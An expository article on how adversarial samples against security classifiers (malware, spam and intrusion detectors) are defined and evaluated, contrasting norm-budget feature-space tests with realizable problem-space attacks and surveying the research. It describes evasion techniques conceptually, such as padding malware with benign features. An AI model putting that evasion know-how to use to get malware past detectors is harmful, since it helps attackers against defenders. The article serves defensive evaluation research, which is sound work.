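# Do out-of-distribution adversarial samples matter when testing security classifiers?

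## What an adversarial sample is when the input must be a working attack

A security classifier is a machine-learning program that sorts files, emails, web pages or network connections into harmful and harmless. Security companies use them alongside lists of known threats, because lists miss threats that nobody has catalogued yet. An adversarial sample is an input that someone has altered to make a trained classifier mislabel it. When the aim is to get something harmful labelled harmless, researchers call the attempt evasion.

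Evasion is older than the well-known experiments in which slightly altered photographs fool image classifiers. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, traces the first studies, which were about spam, to 2004. A simple spam filter adds up a weight for each word in a message, so spammers misspelled the words that counted against them and added words typical of legitimate mail. These changes helped the spammer only if the recipient could still read the message.

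Research on adversarial images took off about ten years later, and keeping the input valid was less of a problem there. If every pixel in a picture of a cat changes slightly, a person still sees the same cat. Keeping the change small was therefore a natural rule for images, and it is still used. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) describes adversarial examples as inputs that are similar to the original, for instance by some measure of distance, and that change the model's prediction. It adds that samples in cybersecurity must also respect the constraints of the application. These two requirements can conflict, because a tiny change to the numbers that represent a piece of malware may stop it from working, and a version that still works may need a large change to get past the classifier.

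### From a file to a verdict

A learned model needs numbers as input, so a program or a PDF must first be converted into a useful list of numbers. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, a survey by Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021), describes the usual process. A function called the feature map turns an object, such as a Windows program, into a list of numbers called the feature vector. Each entry in the list is a feature, and a trained model assigns the vector to a class. Static features are extracted by software without running the file, and include how often each byte value occurs, which readable strings appear, and what the header fields contain. Dynamic features come from running the program in an isolated environment and logging, say, the files it changes or the servers it contacts.

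*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of more than 3.2 million files for training and testing malware classifiers. Its feature map converts a Windows program into 2,568 numbers. They cover the file's size, the results of a search for 76 strings or string patterns, details of the digital signature, and 88 kinds of error or warning that parsing the file can produce. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler encoding that Android detectors often use, in which a feature is 1 if the app has a given permission or calls a given system function, and 0 otherwise.

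The model usually outputs a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which a file counts as malicious. In the experiments of *EMBER* (2018), an earlier dataset in the same series, a threshold of 0.871 detected more than 92.99% of malware, with false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of harmless files. A lower threshold would catch more malware but raise more false alarms. An attacker only needs to get a file's score below the threshold, even if the score is still high.

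### Editing the object and editing the numbers

The problem space is the set of real objects that a classifier judges, and the feature space is the set of vectors that represent them. The difference hardly matters for images, because a picture's vector is more or less the picture, and an altered vector can still be displayed. It matters a great deal for software, because the feature map from objects to vectors usually can't be reversed. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) gives the two mathematical reasons: many objects can share one vector (a count of byte values, for example, leaves out their order), and some vectors belong to no object.

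There are therefore two kinds of attack. A feature-space attack takes the malware's vector *x* and looks for a change *δ* that makes the model label *x* + *δ* harmless. The search is quick for many models because a researcher can compute the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest, and move the vector the opposite way. A problem-space attack edits the program itself, then uses the feature map to compute the edited program's vector. Here the gradient is only a rough guide, because nobody has a general way to turn a step in feature space into an edit of the code.

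Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) point out in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* that a feature-space attack starts from a vector, and nothing in a vector represents the program's ability to do harm. Researchers therefore use a cap or a penalty on how far the vector may move as a stand-in for that ability. The dispute about evaluation arises from this substitution.

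Constrained feature-space attacks are a middle way. As Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) describe them in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, they edit the vector but accept only results that satisfy a written list of rules about the domain. If the list captures every constraint, each vector that passes could occur in reality, but such a complete list is unlikely for anything as intricate as a program.

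Without such rules, a feature-space attack produces what Ling and colleagues call an adversarial feature, as opposed to adversarial malware. The attacker may find no file that matches it. Even a file built to match may be flagged, for instance when the match is only approximate and a few of the file's features differ from those the attacker planned.

### The size of a change

Researchers measure the change *δ* with a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into one number. Four are in common use:

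- L0 counts the features that changed.
- L1 adds up the absolute sizes of the changes.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L-infinity is the largest single change.

If three features change by 3, 0 and −4, the L0 norm is 2, L1 is 7, L2 is 5 and L-infinity is 4. A norm budget caps whichever of these the tester picks, and the tester looks for evasions only within that cap.

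On images, a cap on L2 or L-infinity tends to produce a faint disturbance across all the pixels, while a cap on L1 produces scattered, strongly altered ones, as Biggio and Roli explain. When every feature is 0 or 1, L0 and L1 are equal, L2 is their square root, and L-infinity is exactly 1 for any change, so a cap on L-infinity either forbids every change or allows them all. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, who study network intrusion and phishing, argue in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) that norms other than L0 mostly stand in for human perception and do not apply to such data.

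For most malware, it does not matter whether a person could perceive the change. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) observe in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that the victim does not look at a file's bytes, so a heavily altered program is about as useful to an attacker as a lightly altered one, provided it still runs. Tong and colleagues give two examples showing that the size of a change can be a poor guide to whether it breaks the malware. An attacker can insert many instructions that do nothing, which is a large change by any norm but leaves the malware intact. Removing a single JavaScript tag from a malicious PDF is a minimal change, but it may disable the attack.

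Biggio and Roli trace the habit of looking for the smallest change to work that had little to do with security and used adversarial examples to study how unstable deep networks are. They call it a misconception to carry the habit over into security testing. An attacker who has room to do more would rather push the score well past the threshold than stop just beyond it. Biggio and Roli still recommend a norm budget, which testers would raise step by step while plotting how the classifier's performance falls.

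Testers usually summarize their results as robust accuracy, which Dyrmishi and colleagues define as the fraction of adversarial samples that the classifier labels correctly. This figure may be too low if the test includes samples that no attacker could submit, or too high if it leaves out samples that an attacker could easily submit.

### Existence, function and probability

When people call an adversarial sample unrealistic, they may mean any of three things, and the debate often runs them together.

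One question is whether any object has this vector at all. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) gives the example of a negative port number, which no network traffic can have. Sheatsley and colleagues mention TCP flags on a connection that uses UDP, the other of the internet's two main transport protocols. Other cases are harder to spot. Detectors of network attacks may use the total size of the data sent, the number of packets and the average size per packet. *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2024) notes that the average follows from the other two, so an attack that slightly changes only the average produces a vector that is close to real traffic but impossible.

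Standard attacks often break basic rules of network data. In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) ran seven of them against a neural network for intrusion detection and checked the output against elementary conditions: yes-or-no features must be 0 or 1, and a connection must have exactly one protocol, with a service and a status flag that go with it. Up to 80.3% of the samples failed, depending on the attack. Sheatsley and colleagues had earlier reported up to 82%. Both figures are worst cases, and methods that alter every feature at once did poorly in the 2025 experiments because they also alter the constrained features. A sample that passes the check could belong to some connection, but the rules don't establish that the connection would still carry out an attack.

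A sample is realizable if an object has its feature vector and that object still does what the attacker needs. In Android malware, some feature changes are more likely than others to break the second condition. McFadden and colleagues note that changing a feature from 0 to 1 means adding the corresponding code or permission, whereas changing one from 1 to 0 may mean removing something central to the malware. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, so in practice researchers run tests on the altered program. Preserved function is only one of the four formal constraints that Pierazzi and colleagues place on real attacks.

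A sample can be a working attack and still be out of distribution, meaning that its vector is improbable under the distribution from which the training data came. Some researchers describe natural data as lying on or near a thin region of feature space, the data manifold, and call anything away from it off-manifold. Pierazzi and colleagues mention a version of their attack that penalizes samples in regions of low density, but a working program doesn't have to resemble older ones. The test set of Joyce and colleagues contains 2,709 files from 75 malware families that are absent from the training set, and all of them are real malware that someone submitted to a scanning service. A new family doesn't necessarily have unusual vectors, but real threats do move away from the training data over time, and McFadden and colleagues attribute part of that movement to malware authors trying to avoid detection.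 Classifiers can err badly in regions where they had little training data, which gives attackers some reason to create samples there.

The table shows how the properties combine.

| Sample | Does an object have this vector? | Does it still carry out the attack? | Probable under the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware rebuilt so that its features match those of a common harmless program | Yes | Yes | Yes |
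| Malware padded with more harmless components than any training file contains | Yes | Yes | No |
| Malware stripped of the part that did the harm, now with the features of an ordinary program | Yes | No | Yes |
| A UDP connection with TCP flags set | No | There is nothing to run | No |

A test of whether a sample is realizable cannot replace a test of whether it is in distribution, or vice versa. The padded malware would pass only the first test, and the stripped malware would pass only the second.

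Feature vectors that no object has are, strictly speaking, all out of distribution, because their probability is zero. But nobody knows the true distribution, so testers estimate it from a finite sample. That estimate may well assign the impossible packet average a typical probability, because real traffic lies so close to it.

A validity check can also mistake an unfamiliar sample for an impossible one. Sheatsley and colleagues learned their rules from data instead of writing them by hand. Their method starts with every possible rule of a certain form and removes each one that an observed sample breaks. Some of the remaining rules will be laws of the protocol, but others may only rule out traffic that the dataset happens not to include. Aware of this problem, they show that the strictest version of the method amounts to memorising the training data, and they loosen the rules to give the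 attacker as much freedom as the method allows. Even so, the rules may reject some samples that are possible but unlike those in the dataset.

### An example with six features

Suppose a classifier for programs uses six features, each of them 0 or 1. Feature *m* records a system function that malware often calls, and *p* a permission that tends to go with it. Features *g1* to *g4* record four harmless components that are common in ordinary software. The score is

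4*m* + *p* − 1.5(*g1* + *g2* + *g3* + *g4*) − 1.5

and a positive score means malicious. One piece of malware has *m* = *p* = 1, because its payload, the part that does the harm, needs both. It has none of the harmless components. Its score is 4 + 1 − 1.5 = 3.5, and the classifier flags it.

A tester who allows one changed feature and does not check feasibility has six changes to try. Adding any one of the components brings the score to 2.0, and deleting *p* brings it to 2.5. Deleting *m* brings it to −0.5, so the tester reports an evasion at a distance of one. No attacker can use this evasion, because the payload does not run without *m*. It is also debatable whether the classifier made a mistake, since it labels the program "harmless" and the program now does no harm.

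Another tester allows up to two changes and accepts only those that keep the malware working. Ten vectors qualify, each adding one or two components, and the lowest score among them is 0.5. The classifier flags all ten, so its robust accuracy is 100% and the tester reports that it is robust. But adding a third component is no harder for the attacker than adding the first two. With three, the score is 4 + 1 − 4.5 − 1.5 = −1.0, and the classifier misses working malware.

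A cap of three would have exposed the weakness, provided the tester kept the feasibility check. Without that check, an attack that searches for the smallest successful change would still return the deletion of *m*, and the results would not include the working evasion. Suppose the developer then retrains the classifier on that deletion with the label "malicious" (adversarial training, or hardening), and the weight on *p* rises from 1 to 1.8. The classifier now flags the deletion, which scores 0.3, but still misses the malware with three added components, which scores −0.2. This toy example can't show whether anything similar happens in models with thousands of features, which has to be tested empirically.

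Gimenez and colleagues fix a set of edits that the attacker can make, and call a detector robust if no number of those edits can turn a program it flags into one it passes. The toy classifier fails this test if the available edits are additions. It would pass if added features could never lower the score (monotonicity). Setting the weights on the four components to zero would achieve this, since 4*m* + *p* − 1.5 stays at 3.5 whatever the attacker adds. But a legitimate program with *m* = 1, *p* = 0 and three of the components would then score 2.5 instead of −2.0, which is a false alarm.

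None of these scores depends on how probable a vector is, which we can judge only from the training data. Suppose that many ordinary programs in that data have the permission *p* and nothing else on the list, and that no program has *m* and *p* together with three of the components. Deleting *m* then gives a common vector, while adding three components gives one that never appears in the training data. A tester who discards improbable samples would keep the broken program and lose the working attack. With different training data, the same filter might do no harm.

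Which of these samples, then, should an evaluation count?

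## The case for testing small changes to the feature vector

One approach is to count every vector that the classifier mislabels within a fixed distance of a real attack, even if nobody has built a matching file. Researchers have tested security classifiers this way for more than a decade.

### From PDF keywords to Android manifests

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, set the pattern. They start from a malicious file with vector *x0* and a classifier whose score *g*(*x*) is negative for anything it considers harmless. The attacker's problem is then to

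minimize *g*(*x*) subject to *d*(*x*, *x0*) ≤ *dmax*

where *d* is a distance and *dmax* is the most that the attacker may change. Aiming for the lowest score protects the attacker against a slight shift of the threshold. The cap *dmax* represents the strength of the attack. At zero, the test is an ordinary one on unmodified files, and as the cap rises, the tester plots the share of malicious files that the classifier misses. The more secure classifier is the one whose curve climbs more slowly.

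Their main experiment was on PDF files. Each feature counted how often one keyword occurred, where a keyword names a type of object embedded in the file. Removing an object tends to corrupt a PDF, but inserting one is easy, so Biggio and colleagues also required *x0* ≤ *x*, meaning that no count could fall. The distance was the number of keywords added. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files, linear classifiers missed almost all the malware after 5 to 10 additions. Attackers who did not know the trained model and had to build a copy from 100 files did nearly as well.

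Although this attack edits feature vectors, its changes were easy to reproduce in a file. To raise a keyword count by one, an attacker inserts one more object of that type. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that other feature maps are much harder to reverse.

Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, took the approach to neural networks and Android apps. They state the problem the other way round:

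minimize ‖*δ*‖ subject to *F*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *F*(*x*)

Here *F*(*x*) is the label, and the attacker wants the smallest change that alters it. For any cap on the size of the change, solving this problem or finding the lowest score under the cap gives the same answer to whether the attacker can evade the classifier. The smallest evading change fits under the cap exactly when the lowest score under the cap counts as harmless.

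Grosse and colleagues' networks took as input 545,333 yes-or-no features from DREBIN, a dataset of 123,453 harmless and 5,560 malicious Android apps. Finding the smallest change that fools a network is hard, so they used a search that adds one feature at a time, up to a limit of *k*. The search could not remove features, and it could add only those from the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. Each addition takes one extra line in that file and doesn't change the app's code.

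They set *k* at 20 to keep the altered app a normal size. The average malicious app in the dataset has 62 features, and about a quarter have more than 83. Depending on the network, the attack succeeded on 35% to 84% of the malware it had previously caught, with roughly 10 to 18 additions on average. Pierazzi and colleagues object that a defender could strip out many of these additions beforehand, for example by looking for permissions the app requests but never uses.

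The format is still in use. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes the detector that won a track of an Android malware competition at a 2025 IEEE conference. In that track, the attacker could change up to 25, 50 or 100 of about 1.46 million features, and the organisers ranked entries by how much malware they still detected at the 100-feature limit.

### Labels without a human

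To score a classifier on a new sample, a tester has to know the correct label. That means asking a person about a new picture, or running a new program and checking what it does. A norm budget avoids both. If *x* is malware and *δ* is within the budget, the tester labels *x* + *δ* malware too. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues call this label propagation in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). It lets a tester evaluate a model on points outside any dataset, but only in the small part of feature space near labelled data. They add that the rest is difficult to evaluate automatically.

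Making small changes to the feature vector saves the most work in adversarial training, where the developer needs new labelled samples at every step and can't run a program in a sandbox for each one.

An altered image can safely inherit the original's label as long as the change is faint, but for malware this depends on which features the attack may change. Grosse and colleagues had a specific reason to think that their altered apps were still malicious, because adding a manifest entry doesn't interfere with the code. That reason doesn't apply to an attack that may also delete features. Malware also poses a problem that images don't, because many programs can share one feature vector. If a harmless program and a malicious one have the same features, their vector has no single correct label.

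### A common yardstick, and proofs

Two teams can compare results if they attack their classifiers using the same features, the same norm and the same limit on the size of the change. Tests that edit real files are harder to compare, because the outcome depends on which edits each team's tools can make. Gilmer and colleagues are mostly critical of norm-based limits, but they still take the number of papers that use them as a sign that quantifiable rules help research progress.

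A norm can also let us prove that no change below a certain size will evade a classifier. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so a change *δ* cannot lower its score by more than the largest absolute weight times the L1 norm of *δ*. If the malware scores *s* and the largest absolute weight is *W*, no change with an L1 norm below *s*/*W* can get it past the classifier. In the six-feature example above, the malware scores 3.5 and an addition lowers the score by at most 1.5. Since 3.5/1.5 is about 2.3, we know that one or two additions cannot be enough, without having to try them.

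Developers can also use this reasoning when training a classifier. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) draws on a result from robust optimization about support vector machines, a common type of classifier. Under mild assumptions, training one against the worst possible changes of a limited size is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the weights, and the norm used to measure the changes determines the penalty. If the attacker's changes are limited in L1 norm, the developer should penalize the L-infinity norm of the weights, which is the largest absolute weight. This spreads the weights evenly and forces the attacker to change more features. In the paper's experiments on spam and PDF malware, the classifier with this penalty lost accuracy most slowly as the number of modified features rose.

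Proofs also exist for more complex models. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) defines a distance on the tree of objects inside a PDF. It then measures verified robust accuracy, the share of 3,416 malicious files for which the classifier provably flags every variant within a set distance. The paper's stated aim is to make evasion harder, because ruling it out altogether is extremely difficult.

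*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) uses randomized smoothing, which can be applied to many kinds of model. The system divides the 2,381 features of a Windows program into groups of about 50. It then makes 50 random variants of the feature vector, each with a fifth of the groups set to zero and noise added to some of the remaining features. The classifier labels every variant, and the system uses the majority label. If the majority is large enough, a statistical bound on the vote gives a radius around the original vector within which the label should not change.

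### Counting changes to measure effort

Biggio and colleagues say that the distance should reflect the effort the attacker puts into the changes. Their example is a spammer, who can only alter so many words before the message stops making sense. The cap on distance then represents the point at which the attacker runs out of time or money, or begins to spoil the message.

Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, turn this into a score for classifiers called hardness of evasion. It is the smallest number of features that an attacker must change to get a malicious sample through, averaged over all malicious samples. They argue that real attackers may not find the smallest change, but their knowledge and their control over the data are limited, so fewer of them should get past a classifier that requires more changes.

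Such a score can reveal weaknesses that accuracy doesn't show. Developers often drop less informative features to make a classifier faster. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that a spam filter with a smaller dictionary can be just as accurate on ordinary mail but much easier to evade, because the spammer has fewer words to deal with. They propose choosing features based on both accuracy and how hard the classifier is to evade.

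The argument is strongest where changing each feature takes a separate edit and the edits require about the same effort, as with words in an email. Even Gilmer and colleagues exempt an earlier spam study from their criticism, because it gave a realistic reason to limit the number of changes. The argument is weaker where one edit alters many features at once, or where the attacker can repeat an easy edit indefinitely.

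### The argument from inclusion

The strongest argument for security purposes is probably that a tester doesn't need to know which vectors an attacker can actually produce. If the classifier flags every vector in some set, it also flags every real object whose vector lies in that set. The set may contain impossible vectors, but they only make the test stricter.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that an attacker can edit an object to evade the classifier only if a feature-space attack also succeeds under the constraints that real edits impose on the vector. *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026) relies on the same idea for phishing and network intrusion. It acknowledges that attackers may not be able to set every feature independently, but defends free changes to the vector as a "realistic upper bound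 on adversarial capability".

Let *B* be the set of vectors within the budget, *R* the vectors of all working attacks that an attacker could produce, and *H* the vectors that the classifier labels harmless. If *B* and *H* have no vector in common, then no working attack inside *B* evades the classifier. But the defender wants to know whether *R* and *H* have a vector in common, and the test settles this only if *B* contains all of *R*.

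Robustness within a norm budget does not ensure that a classifier catches all working malware. In the six-feature example, the classifier flagged everything within two additions but missed working malware at three. The theorem of Pierazzi and colleagues has the same limit, because it requires the constraints on the feature vector to follow from what real edits can do. A rule that features can be added but not removed may follow from the attacker's tools, but a cap of 20 changed features does so only if something actually stops the attacker at 20.

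Real edits can also change more features than the attacker planned. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that code inserted for one feature often needs other code to work, and that code adds features of its own. A small planned change may therefore exceed the budget. The 2026 study's "upper bound" favors the attacker by letting features vary independently, but it also limits how far they can vary, so it does not bound real attackers in general.

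The argument from inclusion also assumes that no vector in the set evades, which requires a proof or an exhaustive search. An ordinary attack that finds no such vector is not enough. When Biggio and colleagues attacked neural networks by following the gradient, the networks looked far more robust than the linear classifiers, but the search had stalled because the score was almost flat around many malicious files. A modified search that also steered towards legitimate files got past the networks much more often. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences, mostly for images, that later attacks showed to be weaker than first reported. Computing robustness exactly within a norm budget is NP-hard in general, which means that no efficient method is known.

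Conversely, an evading vector that the tester finds in *B* may not belong to *R*. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues make this point about the competition track they won, where an evading vector does not guarantee that anyone can build a working app to match. Pierazzi and colleagues show that, for such a guarantee, the attacker would need edits that can produce any permitted change to the features. This is realistic for the pixels of an image but usually not for software.

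A proven pass therefore means that no real attack inside the set can evade the classifier, though attacks outside it still might. A failure shows only that a real attack may exist, and someone has to check whether it does. Most classifiers fail once the budget is large, so testers often get the less informative result.

A separate track of the competition gives some idea of how much this matters in practice. Its attacks modified actual apps, changing at most 100 features and keeping the malware working. The table gives the percentage of malware detected, as reported by Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues. DREBIN here refers to a linear detector, SecSVM is a version of it with more even weights, and SVM-CB limits the weights of features that are unstable over time. C-PCT is a neural network updated as new data arrive.

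| Detector | Unmodified malware | Up to 100 changes to the vector | Up to 100 features changed in the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3 | 19.9 | 77.7 |
| SecSVM | 75.4 | 5.4 | 11.7 |
| SVM-CB | 75.4 | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| C-PCT | 59.6 | 0.2 | 35.8 |
| DREBIN | 77.3 | 0.0 | 3.8 |

Every detector did worse against edited vectors than against edited apps, as expected from the argument from inclusion. But the gap ranges from under 3 percentage points to almost 58, so results on vectors are a poor predictor of results on apps. The ranking of detectors also changes, with SecSVM beating C-PCT on vectors but clearly losing to it on apps.

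However, some of the gap must come from differences in the attackers' knowledge and access. Those who edited vectors knew the features and could query the detector without limit, while those who edited apps knew neither the model nor its features. The edited apps hardly affected DeepTrust, whose networks trained on altered vectors, which fits other evidence that feature-space hardening sometimes works.

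Gimenez and colleagues also argue from inclusion, but they define the set as everything the attacker's edits can produce instead of using a norm. If those edits never lower a feature, every vector in the set is at least as high as the original in every feature, so a monotonic classifier that flags the original flags the entire set.

The proof works only with a restricted choice of features. Gimenez and colleagues selected 40 that are hard to reduce automatically, such as the number of sections in a file. Byte histograms don't qualify, because adding more of some bytes lowers the share of all the others. The proof also depends on the list of edits being complete. For instance, an attacker with the malware's source code can remove imported functions, which most off-the-shelf tools for altering programs cannot do. Still, this proof covers heavily altered programs, which a proof for a small norm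 budget leaves out.

### Goodfellow's separate opinion

The 2018 paper by Gilmer and colleagues mainly argues that research on small perturbations has lacked a realistic security scenario. Ian Goodfellow, a coauthor, disagreed with part of the reasoning and gave his own view in the text.

The other authors suggest that a classifier should be easier to attack if it makes mistakes in a larger volume of the space of possible inputs. Goodfellow replies that volume is usually irrelevant, and that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable, and shared by many models. If models share an error, an attacker can prepare a sample on one model and use it against another.

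His example is the fast gradient sign method, a simple attack that shifts every feature by the same amount in whichever direction increases the model's error. For a given input and step size, it produces a single point. Together, these points have zero volume, so a random search would practically never find one. Yet most undefended models misclassify them with very high probability, and an attacker can compute them directly.

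The rarity of adversarial samples in natural data offers little protection, because an attacker doesn't draw inputs at random. This argument doesn't answer the objection that a sample is unrealizable. If no working program has a given feature vector, an attacker can't use it, however easy it is to calculate.

Goodfellow also wants testers to weight errors by the conditions a system will face in use. Assuming no attacks is too optimistic, and assuming constant attacks is too pessimistic. Suppose that hardening raises the error rate on ordinary inputs by *a* and lowers it under attack by *b*, and that a fraction *p* of inputs are attacks. Hardening then reduces the overall error rate if *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). In a comparison of image classifiers that Goodfellow cites, one hardened model was worth using only if attacks of the tested kind made up at least 7.1% of inputs. Another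 was not the best choice at any value of *p*.

In a footnote, he argues that small-norm research is useful basic research when it reveals basic techniques or shortcomings of deep networks, and that it may later have implications for security. This claim is more modest than the others because it doesn't require the test to resemble any attack.

In the same paper, Goodfellow and his co-authors concede that by 2018 solutions to the norm-budget problem had not carried over to other problems. He and two colleagues had originally intended it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solutions would carry over. The best defences were essentially those that trained directly on the metric, and they did not seem to work against other kinds of attack. One defence for recognizing handwritten digits had survived many attempts to break it within its budget, which let each pixel change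 by up to 0.3. Gilmer and colleagues reduced its accuracy to zero by altering the background pixels without regard to any budget, while leaving the digits legible.

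## The case for testing whatever serves the attacker's goal

Gilmer and colleagues use a definition that counts an input as adversarial if an attacker designed it to make the model err. The input doesn't have to resemble any other, so a spam email written from scratch and a photograph with a few altered pixels both qualify. Under this definition, the norm budget is one possible assumption about what attackers can do, and researchers who rely on it for security need to show that it fits some real attacker.

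Gilmer and colleagues thought hardly anyone had shown this. They surveyed more than fifty papers with nearly identical rules, under which the attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data and may change it by no more than a fixed distance. They accept these rules for studying how neural networks behave, but object when researchers claim that such work makes systems more secure.

### What an attacker may submit

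In place of the single rule, they describe five action spaces, meaning sets of inputs from which an attacker can choose.

The tightest constraint is *indistinguishable perturbation*, where the attacker receives a random input and must return one that a person cannot tell apart from it. Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling case of a real product or service where an attacker would need to do this. Attackers often benefit from being discreet, for instance because the attack goes unnoticed for longer, but if an invisible change fails, they can usually try a visible one. The favourite example in the literature was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down, without knowing anything about machine learning.

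In *AdVersarial*, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) replied with the counterexample of ad-blockers that recognize ads by how they look on the page. An advertising network has to get a specific ad past the blocker, so it can't keep producing new ads until one gets through, and it doesn't want the user to notice any tampering. This seems a fair counterexample, but it depends on a person looking at the altered input, and people rarely look at the bytes of a program.

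In a *content-preserving perturbation*, the attacker still starts from a given input but may change it in any way that keeps its content. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match must evade software that scans for copies of the broadcast. The viewers want the attacker to succeed and will tolerate odd cropping or a large border as long as they can follow the fight.

A *non-suspicious input* can be anything that a person would take for real. Gilmer and colleagues imagine a face recognition system that should keep a group of people out of a building, with guards watching the entrance. Any member of the group may try to get in, wearing any disguise, as long as the guards see what looks like an ordinary, uncovered face.

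A *content-constrained input* can be anything that carries the required content. A spam email has to deliver its advertisement, but the spammer can choose the wording and layout. Gilmer and colleagues also include malware, which they call payload-constrained input, because the program only has to perform its intended function and human perception may play no role.

Finally, an *unconstrained input* can be anything. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone by fooling its face recognition doesn't have to convince a guard or deliver a message. The thief does have to produce a physical object, but Gilmer and colleagues treat such limits separately because they can apply to any of the five categories.

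For malware, the payload constraint requires only that the sample be realizable. The attacker can change the program by any amount, and the result need not resemble older malware.

### Malware authors and the norm budget

Two of the papers in the survey, including the Android study by Grosse and colleagues, defend malware classifiers against changes to a small number of features. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that malware authors would only modify a randomly drawn sample, let alone make only changes that are small when counted in the defender's features. Malware authors consider those features only when doing so helps them evade detection. They can edit a program in many ways without changing its essential function, and sophisticated ones were already writing polymorphic viruses, which encrypt the payload and randomize the code that decrypts it.

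They do not conclude that such classifiers are useless. A classifier that a determined attacker can fool may still catch known malware families that unsophisticated attackers reuse, or help a security company send each new sample to the right analyst. It may also be worth having if its features are hard for attackers to alter.

The practice they criticized has continued. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) requires altered malware to keep working, but also caps the norm of the change at a value "chosen to preserve malware functionality". The examples from Tong and colleagues showed that a cap alone cannot ensure that malware still works. If the tester checks this separately, the cap only excludes working malware that has changed a lot.

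### Where the attacker starts

A norm budget limits how far an attacker can move from a starting sample, which testers normally take from the malware in their own test set. Whether attackers also have to start from a sample they did not choose is a separate question from how far they can move.

Gilmer and colleagues credit the distinction to earlier work on spam. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) describe a spammer who disguises messages to get past a filter. In a targeted attack the spammer has one particular message to deliver, while in an indiscriminate attack any spam will do, so the spammer can modify several campaigns and see which gets through. Some attacks have no starting point. Gilmer and colleagues show a spam image that its maker composed from scratch to avoid detection, so there is no original to measure a distance from.

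The choice matters because tests usually report an average. Suppose a tester has ten pieces of malware, nine of which need 40 changes to evade the classifier and one of which needs 2. The average is 36.2 changes, but an attacker who can use any of the ten needs only 2. Robust accuracy has the same problem, because if a classifier withstands every permitted change to 90% of samples, an attacker can still use the other 10%.

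In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) measured how many queries an attacker saves by choosing the easiest images to attack, using image classifiers that the attacker can query but not inspect. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their attack needed 14,828 queries per image on average, but only 1,522 for the easiest tenth of the images. On CIFAR10, a set of small pictures, it needed 933 on average and 51 for the easiest tenth. These comparisons rank the images in hindsight, whereas a real attacker would have to guess which ones are easy. Even so, when Suya and colleagues ordered 100 ImageNet pictures by easily computed signals available beforehand, they reached ten successes with over 70% fewer queries than in random order. Malware samples may vary more or less in difficulty than photographs do.

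How much choice malware authors have over which program to use depends on their goal. A criminal who wants access to a company's network may have several tools that would work, while one who sells a specific program has to get that program past the detector. An evaluation for the first kind of attacker should look at the samples that most easily evade detection, while an average across samples is more informative for the second.

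### The test set attack

Attackers who can choose their starting input may not need to change it. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. They propose it as a quick check on any set of rules for what attackers may do. If this attack would serve the adversary's purpose, a defence that only deals with small changes leaves the adversary an easier option. Every defence in their survey was vulnerable to the attack, because each made some errors on ordinary test data.

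If a classifier misses a fraction *e* of malware, the chance that at least one of *n* samples gets through is

1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

provided that the samples are independent. At the threshold mentioned earlier, the EMBER classifier missed about 7% of malware. Ten independent samples would then give the attacker a chance of about 52%. Real samples are rarely independent, since variants of one program tend to be caught or missed together, and nine failed attempts may alert the defender. Gilmer and colleagues note that a social media site might ban a user after the first prohibited upload, in which case the attacker gets very few tries.

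Hardening a classifier can also make this attack easier. Many of the defences in the survey made the classifier worse on ordinary data. If hardening raises the miss rate from, say, 2% to 4%, an attacker needs an average of 25 attempts to succeed instead of 50, no matter how well the classifier now resists small changes. Gilmer and colleagues want anyone who proposes such a defence to explain why the extra errors are tolerable in the intended application. Goodfellow, in his separate opinion, would decide this by estimating how often attacks occur.

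Their real example was Not Hotdog, a phone app that judges whether a photo shows a hot dog. People on Twitter, presumably without any expertise in machine learning, had posted pictures that fooled it. Some showed everyday things, such as a granola bar or a traffic cone, and one showed a dachshund in a hot dog costume. The dachshund was probably unlike anything in the training data, while the everyday pictures came close to a pure test set attack. The app's users had no reason to care which kind of picture fooled it.

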